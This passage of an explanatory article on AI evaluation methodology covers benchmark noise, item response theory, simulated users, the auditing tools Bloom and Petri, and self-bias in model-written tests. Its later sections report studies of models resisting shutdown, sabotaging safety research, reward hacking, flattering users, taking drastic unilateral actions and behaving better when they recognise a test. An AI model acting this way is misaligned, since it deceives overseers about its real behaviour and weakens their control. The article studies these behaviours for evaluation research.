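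That precision is enough to separate GPT-4o, at 53%, from Claude 3 Haiku, at 18%, but not to rank Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and Claude 3 Sonnet, which all scored between 18.4% and 19.0%. If two of those three took different test sets, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so either could score higher. Scores vary more on smaller sets. HalluLens's long-answer test has only 250 questions, and its main score had an average standard deviation of 1.2 points.

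*Encyclo-K* uses a pool of 21,525 true statements from 62 textbooks and 21,494 false ones that DeepSeek-R1 made from them. During the test, a program rather than a model assembles each question, which presents eight to ten statements drawn at random from this pool and asks which combination is correct.

The stable results mentioned earlier come from three models on five such tests:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
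|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.4% | 26.6% |

The models' ranking never changed, but they were at least eight points apart and each model's score varied by only two or three points, so a reversal was very unlikely. On the main leaderboard, GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, and the five tests don't show whether a lead that small would hold in a new draw.

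A new *Encyclo-K* test also changes less than it seems to, because it uses most of the same statements in different combinations. A standard test has 5,038 questions with about nine statements each, so it has roughly 45,000 places to fill from a collection of 43,019 statements. This reuse helps keep the difficulty stable but limits the protection against leaks. A model that had memorised which statements are false could answer every combination, although *Encyclo-K* argues that there are too many combinations to memorise.

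### Stable topics and unstable difficulty

Dammu, Naidu and Shah (2025), in *DYNAMIC-KGQA*, checked the topics of their new questions but not the scores. Their system starts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film character and a video game in which he appears. It selects a small group of connected facts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes questions about them. Three other models check each question and its answer, and the system keeps the pair only if all three approve. To make a new version of the test, the system shuffles the order of the facts and increases the randomness of Claude's output.

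Dammu and colleagues made three versions of a 2,000-question test. Any two versions had 8 to 15 identical questions and about 310 to 320 paraphrased ones, and the rest were different. A language model sorted the questions into six broad topics, such as sports and politics. The share of questions in each topic barely changed between versions, and the differences were not statistically significant (all $p$-values were above 0.6).

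This result was almost guaranteed because all three versions used the same 2,000 groups of facts. A group of facts about a football club, for example, will always produce a question about sport.

It also doesn't show that the versions were equally hard. Dammu and colleagues give an example with questions about John McClane, the hero of the *Die Hard* films. One asks who created the character, which takes a single fact. Another asks which company made the video game he appears in, so the target must first identify the game and then its maker. Both questions are about entertainment, so two versions could cover identical topics, yet every target could score lower on the one with more two-step questions. Targets that took different versions would then appear to differ only because one version was harder, as in the earlier example with 40% and 60% hard items.

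Checking this requires giving the same targets several versions of the test and comparing the scores, as HalluLens and *Encyclo-K* did. Dammu and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Keeping scores comparable between rounds

One compromise is to write a single test set and keep it private. This slows leaks, but the researcher still has to send the questions to the targets, and a developer who runs a target on its own computers could in principle keep a copy. Secrecy also doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, since a developer who learns only the final scores can still use them to choose between versions. It also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

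Researchers who publish their items can make leaks less likely or easier to detect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes two methods. One adds a unique string of characters to the published test so that developers can filter out pages that contain it, which works only if they do the filtering. The other, from Ishida and colleagues, gives each question several acceptable answers and records only one as correct. If each question has two equally good answers and the researcher picks one at random, a model that hasn't seen the answer key is unlikely to score much above 50%, so one that scores 90% has probably seen it. Faulty items can accidentally reveal leaks too, because a model that matches many wrong reference answers may have memorised them.

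Another compromise is to write a new shared set for each round and compare only models tested on the same set. To connect two rounds, the researcher also tests some of the old targets on the new set. This takes little extra work and preserves the benefit of paired comparison, but it fails when a developer has withdrawn an old model.

The generator or the judge may also have to be replaced. TruthfulQA originally relied on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 to mark answers. Bang and colleagues report that the underlying model is no longer available and that most researchers now use a multiple-choice version of the test instead. They found that this version may have marked more than 200 factually correct responses from one Llama model as wrong. Researchers can keep using a generator whose weights they have downloaded, and anyone can download the weights of the one that writes HalluLens's short questions.

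When the old targets are gone, researchers can use *anchor items*, a small group of questions that appear in every round. Suppose A scored 70% on the first set and 68% on its 100 anchor items. A year later, A is unavailable, and a new target, C, scores 66% on the second set and 78% on the same 100 anchors. C scored ten points higher than A on the questions they share but four points lower overall, so the second set was probably harder.

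That conclusion is only probable, because a gap on 100 shared items can easily have a standard error of about six points. With 400 shared items, the standard error would fall to about three points, but much of the test would then be old.

Anchors are also the items most likely to leak, because they stay in use the longest. If C had seen them during training, it would look better than it is, and the new set would look harder than it is. Comparing the anchors with one another helps guard against this. If new models have improved slightly on most anchors but enormously on five, those five have probably leaked and should be removed.

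### Choosing items from a calibrated bank

Comparing A and C on the anchors alone ignores most of their answers. *Item response theory*, which exam designers have used for decades, makes it possible to use all of them. In a common version, the probability that a target with ability $\theta$ gets an item right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A target whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The number $a$ is the item's *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the chance rises with ability. If $a = 1$, a target one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a target one unit below has 27%. If $a = 2$, the chances are 88% and 12%.

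Researchers first give a large bank of items to many models and estimate $a$ and $b$ for each item. They can then test a new target on any part of the bank and find the ability that best explains its right and wrong answers. Two targets can take different items and still get comparable scores, because success on a hard item is evidence of higher ability. Scores from different paths through a question tree need this kind of correction.

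A calibrated bank also makes it possible to choose the most useful item for each target. The information an item provides about ability is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

An item provides the most information when the target has a 50% chance of getting it right, and only about a fifth as much when that chance is 95%. An adaptive test estimates the target's ability, gives it the most informative remaining item, updates the estimate and repeats.

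Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the published results of 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during their training. On MMLU, the adaptive test gave steadier scores than a random selection with fifty times as many items, and it better predicted how the models would rank on a related benchmark.

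It also beat older methods for shortening benchmarks. Compared with a method that uses ten items per benchmark, it cut the average error in predicted rank from 20.0 to 10.1, and a measure of how much scores jump between neighbouring points in training from 28.3 to 10.7. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to item response theory and the steadier scores to adaptive selection. They also find that many items with low discrimination have wrong reference answers. The selection rule rarely picks low-discrimination items, which would be useful if a model wrote the item bank. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests.

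The adaptive test can give targets different questions only because researchers have already given all of the questions to the same 102 models, so these results don't contradict the case for giving every target the same questions. Each newly generated replacement bank would need its own round of calibration. The bank is also a fixed set that can leak, and a leaked question will seem easier for some targets than its recorded difficulty suggests. The formula also gives each target a single ability, so it can't represent a model that is good at most economics questions but bad at those on Fordism. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate ability for each benchmark, and they got worse results when they tried statistical models with several abilities.

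Wang raises a more basic doubt, arguing that high prediction noise makes it hard to judge individual items. He cites two earlier studies, one of them his own, in which item response theory worked poorly for language models. Suppose each model in the stronger half of a group of 102 has a 55% chance of answering an item correctly, and each in the weaker half has a 45% chance. If each model answers once, the weaker half will get more right answers about 13% of the time, making a sound item look faulty. In a bank of 5,000 such items, this would happen to about 650. Wang concludes that with this much noise, a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal.

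The two positions may be compatible. Five of the six benchmarks that Hofmann and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so researchers can usually read a model's preferred option directly from its probabilities, which removes most of the prediction noise. Wang's concern applies more to tests where targets write long solutions or work as agents. To estimate the difficulty of those items reliably, researchers would need several answers from each model to every item, and collecting them could easily take more computation than giving every target the whole test.

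## What changes when the questions are written live for each model?

A fixed question can't depend on the model's earlier replies. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a shop's customer service model keeps to the refund policy when a customer argues. The customer's second message has to answer the model's first reply, so no message written in advance can suit every model.

Some tests use pre-written user messages, but *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow, and *TurnFlow* (2026) points out that such tests leave out how a user would react. Real people could play the customer, but Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting them for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat.

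Many researchers therefore have a language model play the user, and sometimes the software tools as well. This makes the tested models harder to compare, because each gets its own conversation, but it lets researchers measure things they can't with a list of questions, such as how well a model uses advice.

### Giving hints to a programmer

Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, gave five models programming tasks from a set of 55. Another model, the interviewer, sees a correct solution, the target's program and any errors the program produced. It writes hints about the requirements that the program fails to meet, and the target tries again. A judge then counts how many requirements the program meets. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, the average percentages were:

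| Target | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |

Without hints, GPT-4.1-mini performs about as well as the best model. With hints, it falls behind GPT-4o-mini, apparently because it handles repeated feedback badly, which a single-attempt test would not have shown. GPT-3.5's performance dropped sharply, partly because it often failed to write out the complete program again.

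The gains depend on the interviewer, though. Most models barely improved when GPT-4o-mini wrote the hints. Some hints also give away much of the answer. One names the dataset to load and the function that loads it, so a target can raise its score just by copying. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the same interviewer may help some models more than others. Scores also vary so much from task to task that o4-mini's two-point lead over o3-mini could be chance.

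### How Bloom works

Bloom, the tool that Gupta and colleagues released in December 2025, writes both the scenarios and the conversations. The researcher provides a *seed*, which contains a description of a behaviour, any example conversations, and settings such as which models to use. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour.
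2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. Each one describes a situation, a simulated user and the instructions that the target will receive.
3. **Rollout.** A model holds a conversation with the target based on each scenario, playing the user and any software tools. It stops at a turn limit, or earlier if the target shows the behaviour.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour, and another model summarises the results.

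Gupta and colleagues tested models for four behaviours: encouraging delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when they should be neutral. A scenario for the first might involve a user who believes in a telepathic link with a pet, and the judge checks whether the target plays along or brings the user back to reality.

For each of 16 models, Bloom produced three suites of 100 conversations per behaviour, for a total of 4,800 conversations per behaviour across all the models. Claude Opus 4.1 filled every evaluator role. The main measure is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that scored 7 or more.

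Bloom can write different scenarios every time, yet a target model's elicitation rate usually varied little between its three suites. Even so, if a target shows a behaviour in half of its conversations, chance alone gives the rate from a 100-conversation suite a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Averaging three suites reduces the standard error to 2.9 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 4.1 points, so it must be at least about eight points to be statistically significant.

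The small variation suggests that Opus 4.1 writes similar tests, on average, when it gets the same seed. Because Opus 4.1 ran all three suites, we can't tell what results another evaluator model would produce.

### Unstable scenarios and changing evaluators

Individual scenarios are less stable than whole suites. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with a high or low average score gave much the same result every time, but those with a middling average varied widely. The researchers found the same pattern when they made small changes to a scenario instead of repeating it exactly.

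Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. On a scale from 1 to 10, five scores that average 9.5 must all be fairly high, so their standard deviation can't exceed about 1.1. When scores average 5.5, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5. But a scenario could average 5.5 by scoring 5 or 6 every time, so the wide variation does show that small differences in a conversation can lead the target to score high or low. Running scenarios with middling averages more often would be a sensible use of extra computation.

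The test can change considerably depending on which model writes the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had several models write single-message political questions. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The model being tested could easily look more or less politically biased depending on whose questions it answered.

The results also depend on which model runs the conversation. To check that Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave oddly and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of ten odd behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. They then kept the scenarios for some of these behaviours and changed only the model that ran the conversations. One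 target had instructions to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six points higher when the other evaluator models did.

Changes like these would matter less if they left the order of the targets alone. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favour themselves, and repeated the ranking under different settings. They measured the agreement between rankings with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they show no overall agreement. It can be converted into the average correlation between two rankings:

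| What changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Maximum length of conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so 0.38 is weak evidence that the models kept their order when reasoning effort changed. Gupta and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased model in nearly all configurations. It probably did not rank least biased at all four effort levels, because that alone would give a W of at least 0.6.

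### Bloom's static mode

Bloom can also give every target the same text. To do this, the researcher has the ideation model write exact prompts and tells the rollout model to use them word for word. Gupta and colleagues offer this mode for cases that need exact comparability between models. They warn that Bloom's normal mode can't guarantee identical conditions, which a researcher would need when comparing, for example, two versions of a test that differ by one word.

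The static mode works only for single-turn tests, where the target receives one message and replies once, so the evaluator never has to react to a reply. This mode produces a shared test set like those described earlier, with the same benefit from paired comparison, but it can't measure behaviour that appears only after several turns.

### Petri and the problem of second chances

Petri is meant for exploring. It starts from a *seed instruction*, a paragraph describing one situation to test. A model called the *auditor* invents the details and simulates the user and any tools, and the judge scores the conversation on up to 38 built-in dimensions. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, gives a default limit of 30 turns. It refers researchers who want a reproducible measure of one behaviour to a version of Bloom that now runs within Petri.

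Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that Petri's scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, because a target's average depends on how many seed instructions could plausibly bring out a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. To rely less on any one evaluator, Anthropic ran all 181 seed instructions with two auditors and had three judges score each conversation, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target.

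The auditor can also *roll back* a conversation to an earlier point and try something else, often because the target refused or suspected a test. This helps with exploring but leaves several branches of the same conversation. Researchers then have to decide how to count a case where the target mentions being tested on the first branch but not on the second.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they used an adapted version of Petri to check whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. They report each result in three ways: whether something happened on the last branch, whether it happened on any branch, and the share of branches on which it happened.

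These can give very different answers. Suppose a target mentions being tested on 40% of branches, and the auditor rolls back whenever this happens, up to twice. If the branches are independent, the target mentions it on at least one branch in 40% of scenarios. It mentions it on the last branch only if it does so three times in a row, which has a probability of $0.4^3$, or about 6%. The average share of branches is

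$$0.24 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.096 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.064 \times 1 = 0.248$$

or about 25%. Without rollbacks, all three methods would give 40%. The last-branch figure depends heavily on the auditor's persistence, and Souly and colleagues use it as a measure of how well the auditor can find a branch on which the target doesn't mention testing.

Researchers can also switch rollbacks off. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in the main experiments of *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* to simplify measurement.

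### Separating the target from the auditor

When an auditor reacts to a target, the score reflects the behaviour of both. Suppose targets A and B behave identically. Each flatters the user in 10% of relaxed conversations and 40% of tense ones. B writes more bluntly, though, and the auditor responds by making 70% of B's conversations tense, compared with 30% of A's. The flattery rates are then

$$A: 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.19 \qquad B: 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.31$$

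B appears much more flattering, although both models would behave the same way in any given conversation. Running more conversations would only give a more precise estimate of this 12-point gap.

Whether the gap is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If B's bluntness would also make real users tense, they too would get more flattery from B. A live test can measure effects like this only if the auditor reacts as people do.

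Giving every target the same auditor doesn't guarantee that the auditor affects them all equally. Souly and colleagues told their auditor to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned harmless tasks into questionable ones. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's maths into one about training models to solve students' homework instead of teaching them, which targets sometimes refused. After the researchers removed the instruction and made the task descriptions more neutral, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but a preview version of Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

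Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026). They gave Petri's auditors different background material and checked how the scores changed. They used two auditors (GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5) and two targets (Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash), with about 20 conversations for each combination. In one condition the auditor could look through a real codebase, and in another it could read transcripts of the target taking an existing benchmark on a similar behaviour.

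The largest effects were on *reward hacking*, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible programming task. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Auditor | Target | No material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok | DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok | Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

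The targets were the same in every column, but Grok looks almost free of reward hacking in one condition and extremely prone to it in another.

Along with transcripts showing each target's habits, the auditors had received the benchmark's abstract, which contains nothing about the target. When Slater and colleagues gave them only the abstract, reward hacking rose nearly as much as it had with both. The auditors had probably learned more about what to test for than about the target. When the researchers described reward hacking in another way, the transcripts made no difference, but the codebase still lowered the scores of three of the four pairs. The codebase may have limited the range of tasks the auditors came up with, or it may have made the tasks more realistic and the targets more careful.

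For flattery, even the gap between two targets depends on the auditor. With no background material, DeepSeek scored 2.4 points higher than Grok when GPT-5.6 was the auditor and 5.1 points higher when Grok was. When GPT-5.6 had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 0.9 points lower than Grok. That 0.9-point gap could be chance, but the change from 2.4 points higher to 0.9 points lower probably isn't. Slater and colleagues suggest trying several auditors in a pilot study before relying on one, which seems like a minimum precaution.

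### Do simulated users behave like people?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a GPT-4o agent handles requests from a shop's customers. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, and the same agent completed 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The researchers then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, which they had sorted by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with GPT-4o as the customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with GPT-4o, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of attempts.

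Chance may explain part of the improvement on the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would probably have gone better on a second try with the same simulated customer. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, though it comes from only three tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why simulated users give different results. They are too cooperative and too much alike, and they tend to reveal all their information at the start. When an agent makes a mistake, they quietly change course instead of complaining.

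Researchers can check simulated users before relying on them, but the checks are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, and three existing sets of checks each caught five or six. All three missed a simulated user that favoured one agent by excusing its errors, even though this shifted the agents' scores and ranks. Zhou and colleagues' own checks caught all ten, but they designed those checks with these kinds of failure in mind.

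*SimulatorArena* concludes more optimistically that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people. When Zhou and colleagues compared six ways of simulating users, the one from *SimulatorArena* came closest to reproducing the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions. A simulated user can give the wrong success rate and still rank the agents in roughly the right order.

### How much should a test freeze?

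Researchers can give every model the same scenarios and still let the follow-up messages depend on each model's replies. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used Bloom and Petri to help write scenarios, added some of their own, and had people review all the machine-written ones. They then gave the same 904 scenarios to 24 models. Many scenarios have follow-up messages that the target receives only if a referee model judges that its earlier reply meets a set condition, such as showing signs of giving in.

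This keeps the test close to a shared one. About 78% of model pairs differed significantly in overall score, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the conversations can still differ in length, and the referee can make mistakes. A model that gives in slightly at first gets another chance to fail, while one that resists immediately doesn't. That is reasonable for measuring resistance to pressure, but averaging over individual replies would compare models on different sets of messages, as on the branches of a question tree.

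SimpleAudit gives the auditor more freedom by letting it write its messages during the conversation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tool for organisations such as a Norwegian public agency that wants to compare models for safety but has no suitable benchmark in its language. SimpleAudit fixes the scenarios, instructions, auditor, judge and number of turns. If any of these changes, Gautam and colleagues treat the result as a new test whose scores shouldn't be compared directly with the old ones.

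They measured how much the target, auditor and judge each affected the score, using eight Norwegian scenarios and many combinations of models. Their measure, *partial eta squared*, is the share of the variance that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These shares don't have to add up to 1.)

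Gautam and colleagues argue that the judge matters less than this suggests when comparing targets, because a strict judge lowers every target's score. Changing the auditor, however, can change the gaps between scores. When they used GPT-5, their strongest auditor, the safer models scored so low that the differences between them nearly disappeared. An auditor that makes every target fail is as unhelpful for comparing them as a benchmark on which they all score 95%.

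They recommend running each test ten times, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They compared averages over fewer runs with the average over all ten. For the safer models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, and an average over nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The second figure follows from the first, because leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. The 8.3 figure also implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run score and about 5 points for the gap between two such scores. In a later comparison with 36 scenarios, two models' scores had standard deviations of 4 to 5 points between runs, so a ten-run score there had a standard error of only about 1.5 points.

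The main options are:

| What every target shares | Example | What can differ between targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | Bloom's static mode | Only the targets' replies |
| Every message, with conditions for follow-ups | Petrova and Burden | Which follow-ups a target receives |
| The scenarios | SimpleAudit | The auditor's messages |
| A paragraph about each situation | Petri | The details of the scenario and the auditor's messages |
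| A description of the behaviour | Bloom's normal mode | The scenarios and all the messages |

(TreeEval, which writes questions on fixed topics, is close to the last row.)

Sharing the scenarios takes little effort and keeps part of the benefit of paired comparison, because an unusually provocative scenario tends to raise every target's score. Variation from the conversation remains, but running each scenario several times reduces it. A researcher who wants to compare 16 models on 100 scenarios would do better to have Bloom write one set and reuse it for all 16 than to have it write a new set for each.

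### When targets recognise the test

A target that identifies a conversation as a likely test may behave better than it would with real users. Unlike the difficulty of a shared question, this bias doesn't cancel when targets are compared. Suppose A misbehaves in 20% of real conversations and B in 15%. If A identifies half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate will be 10%. If B identifies none, its measured rate will be 15%, and it will look worse than A.

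Models differ in how often they mention that they might be in a test. Across Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the preview of Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so they may have missed mentions there.

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment can look fake, for example when a simulated tool returns an implausible result, or the task itself can be suspicious, since few people ask a model to help change its own values. Making the environment more realistic helped with the first problem. When the researchers ran ordinary programming tasks in their improved setup, the best model could tell them apart from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.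 The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise as tests.

Bloom has similar problems. Gupta and colleagues found recurring suspicion in four of their 16 models. The judge can flag conversations in which a model is suspicious, and removing them slightly raised the rate of self-favouring in one experiment. But this removes more conversations for some targets than for others, so the remaining scenarios may no longer be comparable.

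In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and had a model check the auditor's messages for realism, so that targets would be less likely to suspect a test. These changes reduced mentions of testing by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. They also made some models less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. The transcripts suggest that some targets missed opportunities to misbehave that had become less obvious, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the targets had better intentions.

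Ahlqvist and colleagues also had a copy of the target criticise the auditor's messages and choose the most realistic ones. They then showed the target pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which seemed more realistic. The share of pairs in which the target chose the test rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. That share would be 50% if the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable, so even the improved tests were still fairly easy to recognise.

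This method also ties the test more closely to each target, because every target helps shape its own conversations. When criticising, GPT-5.5 considered the scenario's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its conversations drifted further from what the researchers had meant to test. When Opus 4.8 took over only the criticism, most of that drift disappeared.

The more realistic conversations raised the average score for worrying behaviour for three targets and lowered it for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour had been drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, in response to blatant wrongdoing, which the realistic conversations rarely contained. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, went along more often with harmful requests that looked like routine work. Greater realism changed which behaviours the test measured, as well as how much of each target's ordinary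 behaviour it revealed.

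## Do models score better on tests they wrote themselves?

OpenAI's three models took the top three places on the CondaQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. That could be chance, but there are good reasons to expect a model to do well on its own questions. The questions may cover subjects it handles well, or use wording it is likely to interpret correctly. It may also make a mistake in a reference answer and repeat it when it takes the test. Giving every target the same questions doesn't remove these advantages, because the other targets don't have them.

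### Measuring the advantage

A high score on a self-written test proves little, since the model may simply have written an easy one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test. (The same group of researchers built BenchMaker.) A model's relative performance on a test is

$$R = \frac{\text{the model's accuracy}}{\text{average accuracy of the reference models}}$$

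and its *generator self-bias* is

$$B = R_{\text{own test}} - R_{\text{human-written test}}$$

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written test, where they also average 50%. Its relative performance is 1.10 on the first and 1.00 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.10.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, use BenchMaker to write tests of mathematics and language understanding. All seven then took all the tests, and the researchers used MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-written versions. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the seven models average 60% on a test, a bias of 0.103 adds about six percentage points to the score of the model that wrote the test.

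The human-written tests are an imperfect standard because some of the models were probably trained on them. A statistical check found signs of this contamination in two of the seven models on MATH and in four on MMLU-Pro. Contamination inflates a model's score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large.

However, contamination can't affect the two averages. The seven models were also the reference models, so their relative performances on any test must average 1, even if some have seen the answers. The average self-bias is therefore the amount by which their average relative performance on their own tests exceeds 1. The figures for individual models are less reliable.

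### Wrong answers help the model that wrote them

To find out where the advantage comes from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time and measured how much the model's relative performance rose above its level on the human-written test:

| Possible source | Questions | Reference answers | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Written by people | The model's own | 0.092 | 0.055 |
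| Choice of questions | The model's own, reworded by o3-mini | From o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Written by people, reworded by the model | From people | 0.021 | 0.006 |

They attribute about 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong reference answers. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects, but that sum is larger than the self-bias itself (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). The effects may overlap, or the first measurement may be too high, because a model probably makes more mistakes on questions people wrote than on questions it chose itself. The order of the three sources is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

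The figures for the choice of questions are the least certain. Human annotators should have reworded and answered the questions, but that would have taken too much work, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as o3-mini would gain points here, and two of the seven models were also from OpenAI.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models, on average, agree with their own answers at least as often as with answers from the whole group. Suppose model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question with probability $p_i(y)$, and writes reference answers in the same way. For $T$ models, the average match with a model's own reference answers exceeds the average match with everyone's by

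$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{y}\big(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big)^2$$

which can't be negative. For example, suppose A answers "12" to a sum 80% of the time and "15" the rest of the time, while B does the reverse. Each matches its own reference answer with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ and the other's with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. It makes no difference which answer is correct.

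The result holds on average, but not for every model. An unsure model can score higher against a confident model's reference answers than against its own. For example, if model A answers "12" 60% of the time and gives one other answer the rest of the time, while model B always answers "12", then A matches its own reference answers 52% of the time and B's 60% of the time.

According to o3-mini, about 12% of the reference answers in the generated tests were wrong. If the generator matched 60% of those wrong answers and the other target matched 20%, as in the earlier made-up example, the generator would gain about five points. An ordinary error rate could therefore account for most of the six-point advantage.

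### Translating self-written texts

A translation test doesn't need reference answers, because a judge can compare each translation with the original. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, used translation to study self-bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts, with set topics, lengths and styles, for each of six language directions: from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6.

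The researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks. These are the average ranks for translations into English, where 1 is best:

| Translator | Gemini writes and judges | GPT-4.1 writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranks first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means the test favours the model that wrote it. Claude's self-bias is 1.12 minus 1.67, or −0.55.

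The researchers repeated the experiment with each model in only one role, to separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations. In one version, the models wrote the texts and an automatic translation metric called MetricX scored the translations. In the other, the models judged translations of texts from FLORES-200, a collection written by people.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
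|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues say that the biases from writing the texts and from judging compound. Adding the judge's role increased the self-bias of all three models, but only Claude's combined bias is larger than the sum of its separate ones. Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves slightly more when they judged human texts than when they both wrote and judged. This may be because the human texts differ from the generated ones in more than authorship. In all three models, judging seems to contribute more to self-bias than writing does.

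### Repetitive texts and less common languages

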